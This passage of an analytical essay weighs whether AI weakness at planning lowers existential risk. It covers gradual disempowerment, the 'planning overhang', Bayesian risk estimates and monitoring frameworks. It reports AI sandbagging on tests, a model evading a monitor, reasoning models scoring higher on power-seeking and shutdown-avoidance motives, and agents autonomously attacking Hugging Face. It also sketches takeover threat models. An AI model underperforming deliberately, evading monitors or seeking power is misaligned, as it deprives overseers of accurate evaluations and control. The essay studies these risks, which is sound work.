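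A language model could write a rough draft of the planner's rules. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves recommend language models as a source of approximate knowledge about actions and their effects, as long as people correct the result. But a planner can make errors in the draft worse, because it searches for any route to the goal, including one that looks easy only because a rule is wrong. If one rule is that a bribed minister always stays loyal to the briber, the planner may produce a coup plan that depends entirely on that minister. In the ring-and-peg domain, a second agent could catch this sort of mistake by reading the plan, but experts argue for years over the corresponding mistakes about politics.

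The objection is much weaker for the technical parts of a takeover. Valmeekam and colleagues mention that analysts use planning to find out whether any sequence of actions would let an attacker into a computer network. An AI could also use a search program to schedule its computing jobs or route supplies. In these cases someone can write down the rules fairly completely, and an agent with access to the system can check them.

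A plan also doesn't always need a single model that covers everything. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of NASA's mission planning, in which human and automated critics each check a plan from their own perspective, and passing a check means only that the critic found nothing to object to. A plan to seize power could go through a similar process, with one critic checking the finances and another the computer security. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that a language model can stand in for people in judging how a plan will look to them. That might catch a clumsy lie, but they would not trust a language model to certify that a plan is correct.

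### Acting without a complete model

People have no complete model of society either, but some have seized power anyway. They try something, see how others react and adjust their plans. An AI agent can do the same, so perhaps it doesn't need a planner or a domain file. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, didn't know how the test's scorer worked, so they ran experiments to find out.

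Kambhampati and colleagues think this reply confuses acting with planning. The ability to take actions doesn't guarantee that the actions will achieve a goal. They argue that many apparent successes of language-model agents come from "forgiving and ergodic" worlds. In an ergodic world, an agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. Blocksworld is ergodic. A hand that moved three blocks at random would eventually build any tower, because there are only 13 arrangements and it can undo every move. Sokoban is not ergodic, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

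A takeover would include some steps that an agent could retry after failing and others that it could not. An agent that guesses a password wrongly can usually guess again, and one that fails to deceive a junior employee may be able to try someone else. But if it reveals its aims to the people who can switch it off, it may not get a second attempt. Trial and error works poorly for steps like that, as it did in the experiment by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, where one impossible action ended an agent's attempt.

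An agent can sometimes make a dangerous step safer by practising. For example, it can rehearse an attack on its own copy of the software and learn from failures that nobody else sees. It can't practise on a copy of the government, so for the steps that matter most it would need to predict well how people will react, and METR found agents weak at this.

The reply shows that an AI could make a lot of progress without a complete model, particularly if no one is watching closely, but not that an AI with poor judgement could succeed. A sceptic who falls back on this point has a reasonable case about present systems. But that case no longer has much to do with planning puzzles, since a search program that needs little computing power can make up for an AI's weakness at those.

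### The planning overhang

Language models might also supply plans to other AI systems. In the 2024 forum post *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, Larks argues that this could make later systems more dangerous. The name comes from "hardware overhang", the idea that if powerful computers are already plentiful when someone invents a dangerous program, the program can use them at once.

Larks argues that if someone builds an AI agent with goals that it tries to maximise, it would skip the stage at which it is too incompetent to do much harm, because it can ask language models for plans. In an older picture of AI development, the first such agents would pursue their goals about as effectively as a person who planned badly and had little influence, and people would have some time to learn from them. Instead, developers first built language models, which were getting good at planning and forecasting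 but, in Larks's view, had no goals that they were trying to maximise.

The argument depends on language models that plan well, so it does not support the claim that bad planners are dangerous. It does challenge people who are reassured because a different AI system cannot plan, or because the best planners have no ambitions. People could use the same models to defend themselves, but they might gain less than the agent would because they can already plan at a human level.

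Larks concludes that it might be better to speed up research on goal-directed agents and slow down research on language models that plan, so that the agents arrive before the overhang grows. One commenter objects that people who make dangerous AI easier to build can't expect everyone else to stop at that point. This objection seems right. The proposal would certainly leave less time before agents arrive, but the gentler start it aims for may not happen, since other developers could keep improving the planners anyway.

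Another commenter would build useful systems out of language models and scaffolding, and ban agents that maximise goals. Larks expects such a ban to fail because researchers like making things. The commenter replies that geneticists would presumably like to clone people too, yet we don't see human clones. The comparison is encouraging, but there is much more money in AI agents than there ever was in human cloning.

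The division between planners and agents has also become less clear since 2024, because most current agents are language models. The ones that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal for days without a separate goal-maximiser directing them. Their goal was only to pass a test, so they weren't the ambitious agents Larks had in mind. But if such an agent did acquire a lasting goal of its own, it would not need a separate language model to supply its plans.

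### People as the planners

A human group could also supply the strategy and use AI to carry it out. People who try to seize power usually need help from many others, including soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or inform on them. AI systems that wrote propaganda, broke into computers and watched for dissent could replace many of those helpers. The systems would only need to handle short tasks, because a person would decide what came next.

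The result would not be an AI takeover as defined here, because people would be in control. It could still be an existential catastrophe if the new rulers made their power permanent and prevented most of what humanity might otherwise have achieved. A model's low score on a planning test is little reassurance, since the plotters can plan for themselves. Their plot could still fail if they quarreled or were arrested, and they would need AI systems that obeyed them and developers who failed to notice.

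Human help could also lead to an AI takeover in the strict sense. Baum's list of useful abilities includes getting people to help, knowingly or not. Someone who believed that AI ought to rule might work out the strategy for it, or plotters might hand over so many decisions to an AI that they could no longer regain control. An AI could then end up in charge without having planned the takeover itself.

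## Routes to catastrophe without an AI that plans

Premise 6 of the sceptical argument is that every serious route to existential catastrophe requires an AI planner. Several researchers have described routes on which no AI system tries to take control of the world. On these routes, people hand over work because AI does it more cheaply, and eventually they can't take it back. If any of these routes is realistic, AI could be an existential risk even if it were hopeless at planning a takeover.

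"Planning" can mean two things here. One is planning within a job, as when a system that runs a warehouse plans next week's deliveries. The other is planning a takeover, which means working towards control of the world against people who would try to prevent it. A system could be good at the first without being able to do the second.

### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so the economy can't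 function for long without meeting people's needs.

AI could remove the dependence in steps like these:

| Step | What drives it | Planning the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace workers with AI | Lower costs, and competitors who do the same | Enough to do each job |
| Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits instead of wages | Lost wages | None |
| Governments automate offices, police and armies | Efficiency, and rivalry with other states | Enough to do each job |
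| Strikes, protests and votes lose their force | Rulers no longer need most people's cooperation | None |

No step in this process requires AI systems to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues write that it can be driven "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", but by people and institutions following their own incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the economic branch from wide use of AI to lost jobs and people who can't afford necessities, and also classifies the process as unintentional.

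The nearest existing example is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. The process might look harmless at first, and rising wages would not be good evidence that people were safe. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

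Redistribution is an obvious remedy. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would keep people fed but leave them dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

### Getting what we measure

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, describes a related loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign that wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because nobody can quickly measure whether he chose well. Christiano expects machine learning to help society much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure.

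Suppose a police force wants less crime and rewards its software for reducing complaints. The software tries fifty versions of the complaints page, and the force keeps the one that brings in the fewest complaints, which is the one with the most confusing form. The software only had to compare fifty numbers to find it, without planning to deceive anyone. If the same thing happened in companies, ministries and investment funds for years, people could know very little about what was going on even though their statistics looked excellent.

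The later stages of the story require more foresight from the AI. Christiano expects people to notice the early problems and improve their measures, until making these corrections becomes too complicated for human reasoning. In his story, large attempts at reform then meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. Trial and error could produce some of this opposition, because a lobbying message that worked would survive for the same reason as the confusing form. But a major reform may happen only once, in which case a system would have to anticipate it, because it couldn't learn to defeat it through repeated trials.

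A commenter on a LessWrong summary of the post, under the heading *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, says that Christiano has capable agents in mind here. So this route involves capable agents, though they don't need to plan a takeover.

### Companies that trade only with each other

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. An "agent-agnostic process" would run in much the same way no matter who carried out its parts. His clearest examples are wars and economies (quoted by Oregon State University's *AI alignment reading group*).

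In one of his stories, the "production web", a mining company automates its management, and a steelmaker and a machine builder do the same. Automated companies can agree on a deal in seconds, so they prefer to trade with each other, and a company that waits for a human manager to approve each order loses business. Eventually the automated companies get everything they need from one another and no longer need human workers or customers. At that point, according to a later paper by Critch and Stuart Russell that Kulveit and colleagues quote, nothing in production or consumption gives the companies a reason to protect human well-being.

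Shutting down one company would change little, because a competitor would take its orders. The process as a whole therefore needs no planner. But each company still has to decide what to produce and when to expand. Baum reads Critch's scenario as starting with AI systems that are advanced in both planning and language.

The story also has a gap if every automated manager does what its shareholders want. Shareholders need to eat, so they would spend some of the profits on food, and a company that withheld the profits would not be serving them. The gap closes if the managers escape their owners' control, but this brings back the familiar problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. It also closes if each company serves its owners while adding to a harm that falls on everyone, as pollution does.

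In remarks that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch names pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as ways the process could end in extinction. He believes there is an "additional 50% chance" of extinction through such a gradual handover, most of it from the 2030s. That figure is far higher than the story alone can support. Pollution on a lethal scale would probably cause some years of illness and failed harvests first, which would give people time to react.

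### How small gains could add up

Small gains in power could add up without any long-term plan, even inside one organisation. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies. Waiting for approval causes delays, so the agent asks for authority to approve orders under £1,000, then under £50,000, and later to negotiate with suppliers itself. Each change would speed up the next month's orders, so the hospital agrees. The agent never plans more than one step ahead, but after some years it controls the budget, and the staff who knew how to order supplies have left.

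Selection can favor AI systems that gain influence, even if they can't plan. Christiano lists organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as things that tend to expand their own influence. Bacteria can't plan, but strains that spread faster replace slower ones. Similarly, customers and developers keep the AI systems that perform well, and systems with more access and larger budgets often perform better.

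A small advantage can matter a great deal if it lasts. Suppose systems with this habit hold 1% of all the resources that AI systems control, and their holdings grow 2% a month faster than the rest. After *t* months their share *s* is given by

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.02^*t*.

The systems would hold half the total after about 232 months, or 19 years. Their gains add up only if people reclaim less than the systems acquire, so an annual review that took back just over a fifth of their holdings would cancel the advantage.

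AI systems could also hold a large share of resources without being in control. People would eventually try to take back a budget or switch a system off, and the result would depend on how many systems resisted at once. One commenter on Christiano's post compares simultaneous resistance to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which might well succeed but is unlikely to happen unless the leaders can coordinate and trust each other's promises.

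Another commenter replies that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination. Each warlord could plan a campaign, so the example supports the idea that capable planners could take over without a *joint* plan. It provides little evidence about systems that can't plan at all.

### Failures that spread

AI systems might instead do great damage by failing together. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that one unusual input can make many similar agents fail at once, and that the failure can look like agreement. If three independent checkers each miss 1% of errors, all three will miss about one error in a million, but three copies of the same checker may all miss one in a hundred.

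One failure in ordinary software can already cause many others. *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) describes the outage at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, when a breakdown in one layer cut off critical services to many unrelated organisations. Azure and Cloudflare also had outages within about a month. None of these outages required a planner, but engineers were able to restore the services.

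Christiano describes a failure from which people could not recover, at a time when police forces, armies and government offices depend on AI. A war or natural disaster puts some of the systems in situations unlike any in their training, and they go wrong. This makes the disturbance worse, which causes more systems to go wrong. He thinks human panic would add to it.

A cascade of malfunctions could happen without any AI planning it. But Christiano thinks people could not recover because the systems left afterwards would seek influence and be too sophisticated to remove. If the systems were merely broken, the survivors could leave them switched off and rebuild, perhaps after terrible losses.

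Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, which would arrive as one sudden event, from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller harms would build up until they passed a critical threshold. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. Her broader view, which includes gradual catastrophes, seems right because a slow loss can be as drastic and permanent as a sudden one.

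*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her main scenario, in which manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological attacks, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. People could supply whatever planning the attacks and surveillance needed. The last step is the hardest to defend, because many states have collapsed and later recovered or been replaced by others. An accumulative account has to explain what would prevent recovery this time.

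### Whether an AI that plans badly would get the job

Most of these routes begin with people handing important work to AI. Baum gave a reason to doubt that they will when he wrote in 2024 that limited planning and a tendency to make things up might leave language models "poorly suited to automating the entire economy". If so, those routes still require AI that can plan well enough to be deployed. A company whose AI loses track of the stock every few days, for example, will keep its warehouse staff, who can still strike and whose taxes the government still needs.

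This is the best defence of premise 6. It requires only that AI be bad at planning *within a job*, a much weaker claim than that AI can't plan a takeover. METR's finding that agents are weak at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries gives it little support, because running a payroll doesn't require outwitting anybody. The defence depends on whether agents can keep ordinary work going. The evidence favoured Baum when he wrote. Agents have since completed software tasks that take people many hours, though they are unreliable on the longest ones, and they may be far behind in other kinds of work.

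Unreliable AI can still be worth using if people can check its work cheaply. Suppose a person does a task for £400. An AI attempt costs £20, checking it costs £40, and half the attempts are good enough. The average cost of one good result is then

(£20 + £40) / 0.5 = £120.

The company saves money even though the AI fails half the time, and the cost of human work per result falls from £400 to £80. This calculation would change if checking took as long as doing the work, or if one bad attempt could ruin the business.

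People still do some of the work in this example, but that does not guarantee that they keep their influence. Rentier states also employ people, and they can pay their oil engineers well while neglecting everyone else. Baum's objection blocks gradual disempowerment only if AI stays so unreliable that institutions need large numbers of people, not just a few well-paid checkers.

Some jobs do require strategic planning, such as that of a general who has to anticipate an enemy or a diplomat who has to guess what the other side will accept. Rivals could easily exploit a government that gave these jobs to AI with poor strategic judgement, so people might stay in charge of armies and ministries long after AI had replaced the soldiers and clerks. The few people in charge would then keep their power without having much reason to care about everyone else.

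Institutions may also adopt AI before it is good enough. In Baum's own gradual scenario, people automate so much with language models that they can't remove the models without great suffering. They then lose oversight of the models, which behave more and more erratically. Bad planning would make such a world more dangerous. But it would also make the models worse at maintaining the power stations and chip factories they depend on, so a general breakdown seems more likely than lasting rule by machines.

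Whether premise 6 is true therefore depends on what counts as an AI planner. If the term covers any system that can plan its own work, the premise is fairly plausible, because AI that couldn't do this would probably not replace enough people. A sceptic would then have to show that AI will stay bad at ordinary jobs. If the term covers only systems that plan a takeover, gradual disempowerment is a counterexample, provided it is a realistic route and people could not reverse it.

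### Whether people could turn back

Christiano said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, it is too late to change course, because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems could stop them from reversing the change. The second reason assumes that the systems would resist effectively.

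Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to take work back from AI even if AI didn't resist. Companies and students will stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, so eventually there may be nobody able to do the work. A country that keeps people in charge may also fall behind countries that don't, so limits on AI would need international agreement. The more money those limits cost companies, the more companies would gain by evading them.

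Jedlička objects that such accounts include the feedback that would worsen a decline but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička notes that many workers whom AI affects are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

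This is a strong criticism of the idea that people would lose power without a fight, but it doesn't show that they would win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Although AI can recognise faces in a crowd without strategic planning, staying ahead of an organised opposition that expects surveillance takes a good deal of it. If AI stayed bad at such planning, human rulers would have to do it themselves, and the outcome would look more like a dictatorship with powerful tools than a civilisation that humans no longer controlled.

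The outcome could also vary in severity. In "relative disempowerment", people might be richer than they are now while almost all economic activity served purposes they hadn't chosen. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford food, which could lead to extinction. Whether relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe depends on a value judgment about how much of humanity's potential lies in directing its own future.

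One commenter on Christiano's post doubts that a middle state would last. If AI mostly did what people wanted, they would use it to repair the damage. If they could no longer reverse the damage, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

### A different case from takeover

A sceptic might object, with some justification, that citing gradual disempowerment in response to the planning results changes the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% was for harm from systems that plan and seek power, so someone who rejects his argument on the grounds that AI can't plan could not reuse that figure for Kulveit's argument.

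Defenders of the gradual case have to show that AI can do most work cheaply, that those who hold back will lose out to competitors, that resistance will fail and that the loss will be permanent. No experiment tests these claims as directly as PlanBench tests planning, and rentier states are only a partial analogy. Preventing a gradual catastrophe would also require different remedies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient system can still take someone's job.

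One reply to Carlsmith that stays closer to his argument is that people can supply the planning and strategic awareness an AI system lacks. The makers of the computer worm Stuxnet, for example, supplied both when they used it to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

The gradual and sudden routes could also combine. Christiano thinks that systems seeking influence could turn a slow loss of control into a rapid one. An AI seeking power would have much less to plan if other AI systems already ran the banks, the electricity grid and the army. Weak planning would therefore protect people less once they had handed these over to AI.

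## How far planning results should change an estimate of risk

Planning results are evidence about existential risk only if they would be more likely in some futures than in others. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much reassurance the early failures justified and how much of it the later gains removed. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones. Baum suspects that no one has expert-level knowledge of how likely language models are to cause a takeover catastrophe, so even a survey of researchers might not produce useful figures.

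### A worked example

Let the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next few decades be

*r* = *p* × *a* + *b*,

where *p* is the chance that AI capable of strategic planning appears in that time, *a* is the chance of a catastrophic takeover if it does, and *b* is the risk from routes that need no AI planner, such as gradual disempowerment. Suppose *p* is 0.6, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02. The risk is then 8%, and 6 of those 8 percentage points come from AI planners.

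Now add the failures of 2022 to 2024. Someone who expects capable planners within a few decades should not be very surprised that early language models planned badly, so let the failures have a probability of 0.8 if such AI is coming and 1 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives

*p* = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.55,

and the risk falls to about 7.5%.

Then come the gains that brought the best model level with classical planners by 2026. Let these have a probability of 0.5 if AI capable of strategic planning is coming and 0.1 if it is not. Starting from the revised value of *p*,

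*p* = (0.545 × 0.5) / (0.545 × 0.5 + 0.455 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86,

and the risk rises to about 10.6%.

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The initial odds that such AI is coming are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The failures multiply them by 0.8/1 = 0.8, and the gains multiply them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. The final odds are 1.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 6, or a probability of about 0.86. Only the ratios matter, so a reader who disagrees with the numbers can substitute their own estimate of how many times more likely each result would be if such AI is coming than if it isn't.

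### Which assumptions matter most

| Change to the example | Risk at the start | After the failures | After the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Takeover less likely even with a capable planner (*a* = 0.01) | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Takeover more likely with a capable planner (*a* = 0.5) | 32% | 29.3% | 44.9% |
| Early failures much less likely if planners are coming (0.2, not 0.8) | 8% | 4.3% | 8% |
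| Benchmarks only weakly related to strategic planning | 8% | 7.9% | 8.4% |

*a* limits how much any planning result can change the estimate of risk. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.02, the risk stays between 2% and 12%, even if a test settled whether capable planners were coming. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely even with such planners has little reason to follow the benchmarks closely.

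The early failures would be very reassuring only if they were surprising. To halve the risk to 4%, they would have to be six times as likely in a future without capable planners as in a future with them. But AI once did badly at most of the things it now does well, so there is little reason to expect a period of bad planning to be rare on the way to good planning.

The last row is for a reader who thinks restacking blocks has little to do with outwitting people. This reader might give the failures probabilities of 0.95 and 1, and the gains probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The risk estimate then barely changes in either direction, so the reader should look for better evidence about strategic planning.

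A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. Carlsmith, for example, already allowed for weak planning in his estimate, so GPT-4's failures are no reason to lower it again. Gains on different benchmarks also overlap as evidence. Multiplying the odds by 5 for the gains on PlanBench and by 5 again for those on the 360 competition tasks would raise *p* to 0.97, but training models to write out long reasoning probably explains much of the improvement on both.

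The example also keeps *b* fixed, which is probably wrong. Companies are unlikely to hand most work to AI that can't plan ordinary jobs, so the early failures should have lowered the risk from gradual disempowerment as well. If they halved *b*, the total would have fallen to about 6.5% instead of 7.5%. The later gains would then have increased *b*.

Better planning might also change *a*. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without extended reasoning. The reasoning versions were more capable, but also scored higher on tests of misaligned motives, such as seeking power or protecting themselves from shutdown. If this holds for other models, the training that improved their planning may also have made them more dangerous. But written reasoning lets people discover a model's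 plans, which should lower *a* as long as people read it.

### Counting failures and gains alike

Bayes' rule also limits what a person can consistently find reassuring. Before a test, their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is.

After the early failures in the example, *p* was about 0.55. Large gains had a 32% chance of following and would raise *p* to 0.86. Continued failure had a 68% chance and would have lowered *p* to 0.40, and the risk to 6%. The weighted average is

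0.32 × 0.86 + 0.68 × 0.40 ≈ 0.55.

A person who would have felt safer in 2026 if language models were still failing these tests should feel somewhat less safe because they aren't. The two changes can differ in size, since a surprising result is stronger evidence than an expected one.

This is awkward for anyone who cited GPT-4's scores as a reason not to worry and now dismisses Gemini 3.1 Pro's as irrelevant. It doesn't weaken Saba's argument, which doesn't depend on planning tests, and it does little to weaken LeCun's, because he expects other kinds of AI to plan.

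The same rule applies to people who worry about AI. Someone who dismissed GPT-4's planning failures because present systems were never the concern needs a reason to find the later successes alarming. They may have one, because rapid gains were more likely if capable planners were coming, while early failures were likely either way.

### Training for the test

The sceptic's best answer to these gains is that developers began to train models for this kind of problem. GPT-4 presumably had little training on puzzles like PlanBench's, so its scores reflected whatever general planning ability it had. Later models were trained on large numbers of problems whose answers can be checked. Planning puzzles are problems of this kind, but planning to seize power is not. So scores might have risen even if AI never becomes capable of strategic planning.

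Suppose this raises the probability of the gains in a future without capable planners from 0.1 to 0.4. The gains then multiply the odds by 1.25. This cancels the effect of the failures, and the risk returns to 8%.

This is a serious argument, and METR's finding that agents are weaker at strategic judgement than at software projects is what we would expect if it were right. It explains the Hugging Face attack less well, since agents there coordinated for days on something no one had asked them to do. But even if the argument succeeds, it only returns the sceptic to the starting point of the calculation. To keep the lower figure of 7.5%, the sceptic has to claim that the gains were *just* as likely without capable planners as with them. That is a strong claim, because any general improvement in planning should also make the puzzles easier.

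A sceptic could cite METR's finding directly instead of the puzzles. Suppose the probability of seeing weak strategic judgement in early 2026 was 0.7 if capable planners are coming and 1 if they are not. Adding this evidence to the original example would lower *p* from 0.86 to 0.81 and the risk from 10.6% to about 10.1%. The effect is again small because an ability that will arrive in ten years can easily be missing today.

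### What a real weakness would buy

Even a temporary weakness in planning could be valuable, mostly because it gives people time, though time lowers *a* only if they use it well. If researchers learned enough about controlling AI during a delay to lower *a* from 0.1 to 0.05, the risk in the starting example would fall from 8% to 5%. That is about five times the reduction from the early failures, and it doesn't depend on planners never arriving.

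The delay may not be long. If time horizons keep doubling every seven months, they would grow from 16 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) in about two years, or in 14 months if each doubling took four months. Strategic work may well lag behind the software tasks that METR mostly measures, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly the situation could change, not a forecast of takeover.

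A weakness in planning is also useful because people can measure it. Researchers can't directly see whether a model would seek power, but they can track whether it gets better at long operations or at predicting an opponent. Baum recommends watching all the capabilities on his list, so that developers and governments can take firmer measures if those capabilities increase. He mentions halting further research and development until the danger is resolved as one option. He wants people to prepare in advance because regulation may be impossible after a takeover.

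Baum did not think the models of 2024 justified extreme measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone, had proposed a worldwide moratorium backed by military force, including air strikes on rogue data centres. Baum objected that enforcing it could raise the risk of nuclear war. As long as the danger remained remote, he preferred measures that would help with several problems at once, such as building competent institutions to govern AI.

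By Baum's standard, the case for firmer measures is stronger now than when he wrote, because language models have become much better at planning puzzles and agents have carried out hacking on their own. But he doesn't say how large a change should trigger each response, and without an agreed threshold people can explain away each new result.

### Who tracks planning

Several official and company documents now treat long-range planning or autonomy as something to monitor. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI, lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of large-scale risk. The list includes "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" and, as separate items, operating autonomously and evading human oversight. The experts who led the drafting describe the code as a voluntary way for developers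 to comply with the EU's AI Act, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute has put online.

Developers who sign the code also agree to test a model with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use, and to adjust settings such as how much computation it can spend on an answer. Testing a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off would probably not meet this commitment.

OpenAI gives the subject a lower priority. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 version of its safety rules, makes "long-range autonomy" a research category because OpenAI thinks it could lead to severe harm but doesn't yet judge that it meets the criteria for the main list of tracked dangers. OpenAI was preparing another version of the rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

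The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists executing long-term plans among the capabilities AI would need to escape human control. It concluded that models had become better at planning over the previous year, but that agents still could not operate autonomously for as long as an escape would require. They lost track of their progress and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. Five months later, the agents in the Hugging Face attack adapted to a serious setback. This suggests that an annual assessment may be too infrequent to serve as a warning system, although one incident doesn't refute a general judgement about reliability.

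METR tentatively plans to repeat its study of the companies' internal agents in late 2026. That would be more informative about the risk of takeover than another round of planning puzzles, because the study also covers motive and opportunity, which planning scores can't measure.

Huang and colleagues try to combine these factors in a single number by scoring 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities (including autonomy) and evasion of monitoring, then multiplying the three scores. The combined score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models did something harmful undetected in 400 simulated cases. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.95, and the researchers built the simulations around the same traits they scored. Their finding that capability alone didn't explain the differences is still a useful caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.2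 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often, apparently because it was better at evading the monitor.

### Deliberately low scores

All these monitoring schemes rely on low scores reflecting low ability, but a model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call "sandbagging". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. It adds that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

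A low score could be much less reassuring if capable models sometimes fail on purpose. Suppose a capable model fails a test by accident 5% of the time, and an incapable one fails 95% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that the model is capable by 19. If half of all capable models would fail on purpose, capable models would fail 52.5% of the time, and a failure would divide the odds by only about 1.8.

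There is little reason to suspect that GPT-4 deliberately underperformed on PlanBench, since the prompts attached no consequences to a high score. The concern applies mainly to future tests that decide whether developers may release a model. It also gives much more reason to doubt failures than gains, because a model can deliberately fail to produce a valid plan, while a sound verifier would reject any invalid plan it submitted.

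Evaluators can make sandbagging harder. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, and suggests methods such as extra training or different prompts to draw out abilities the model isn't showing. Reading a model's reasoning may also help, because a decision to hold back might be visible there. For its study of early 2026, METR had access to the raw written reasoning of the companies' most capable models.
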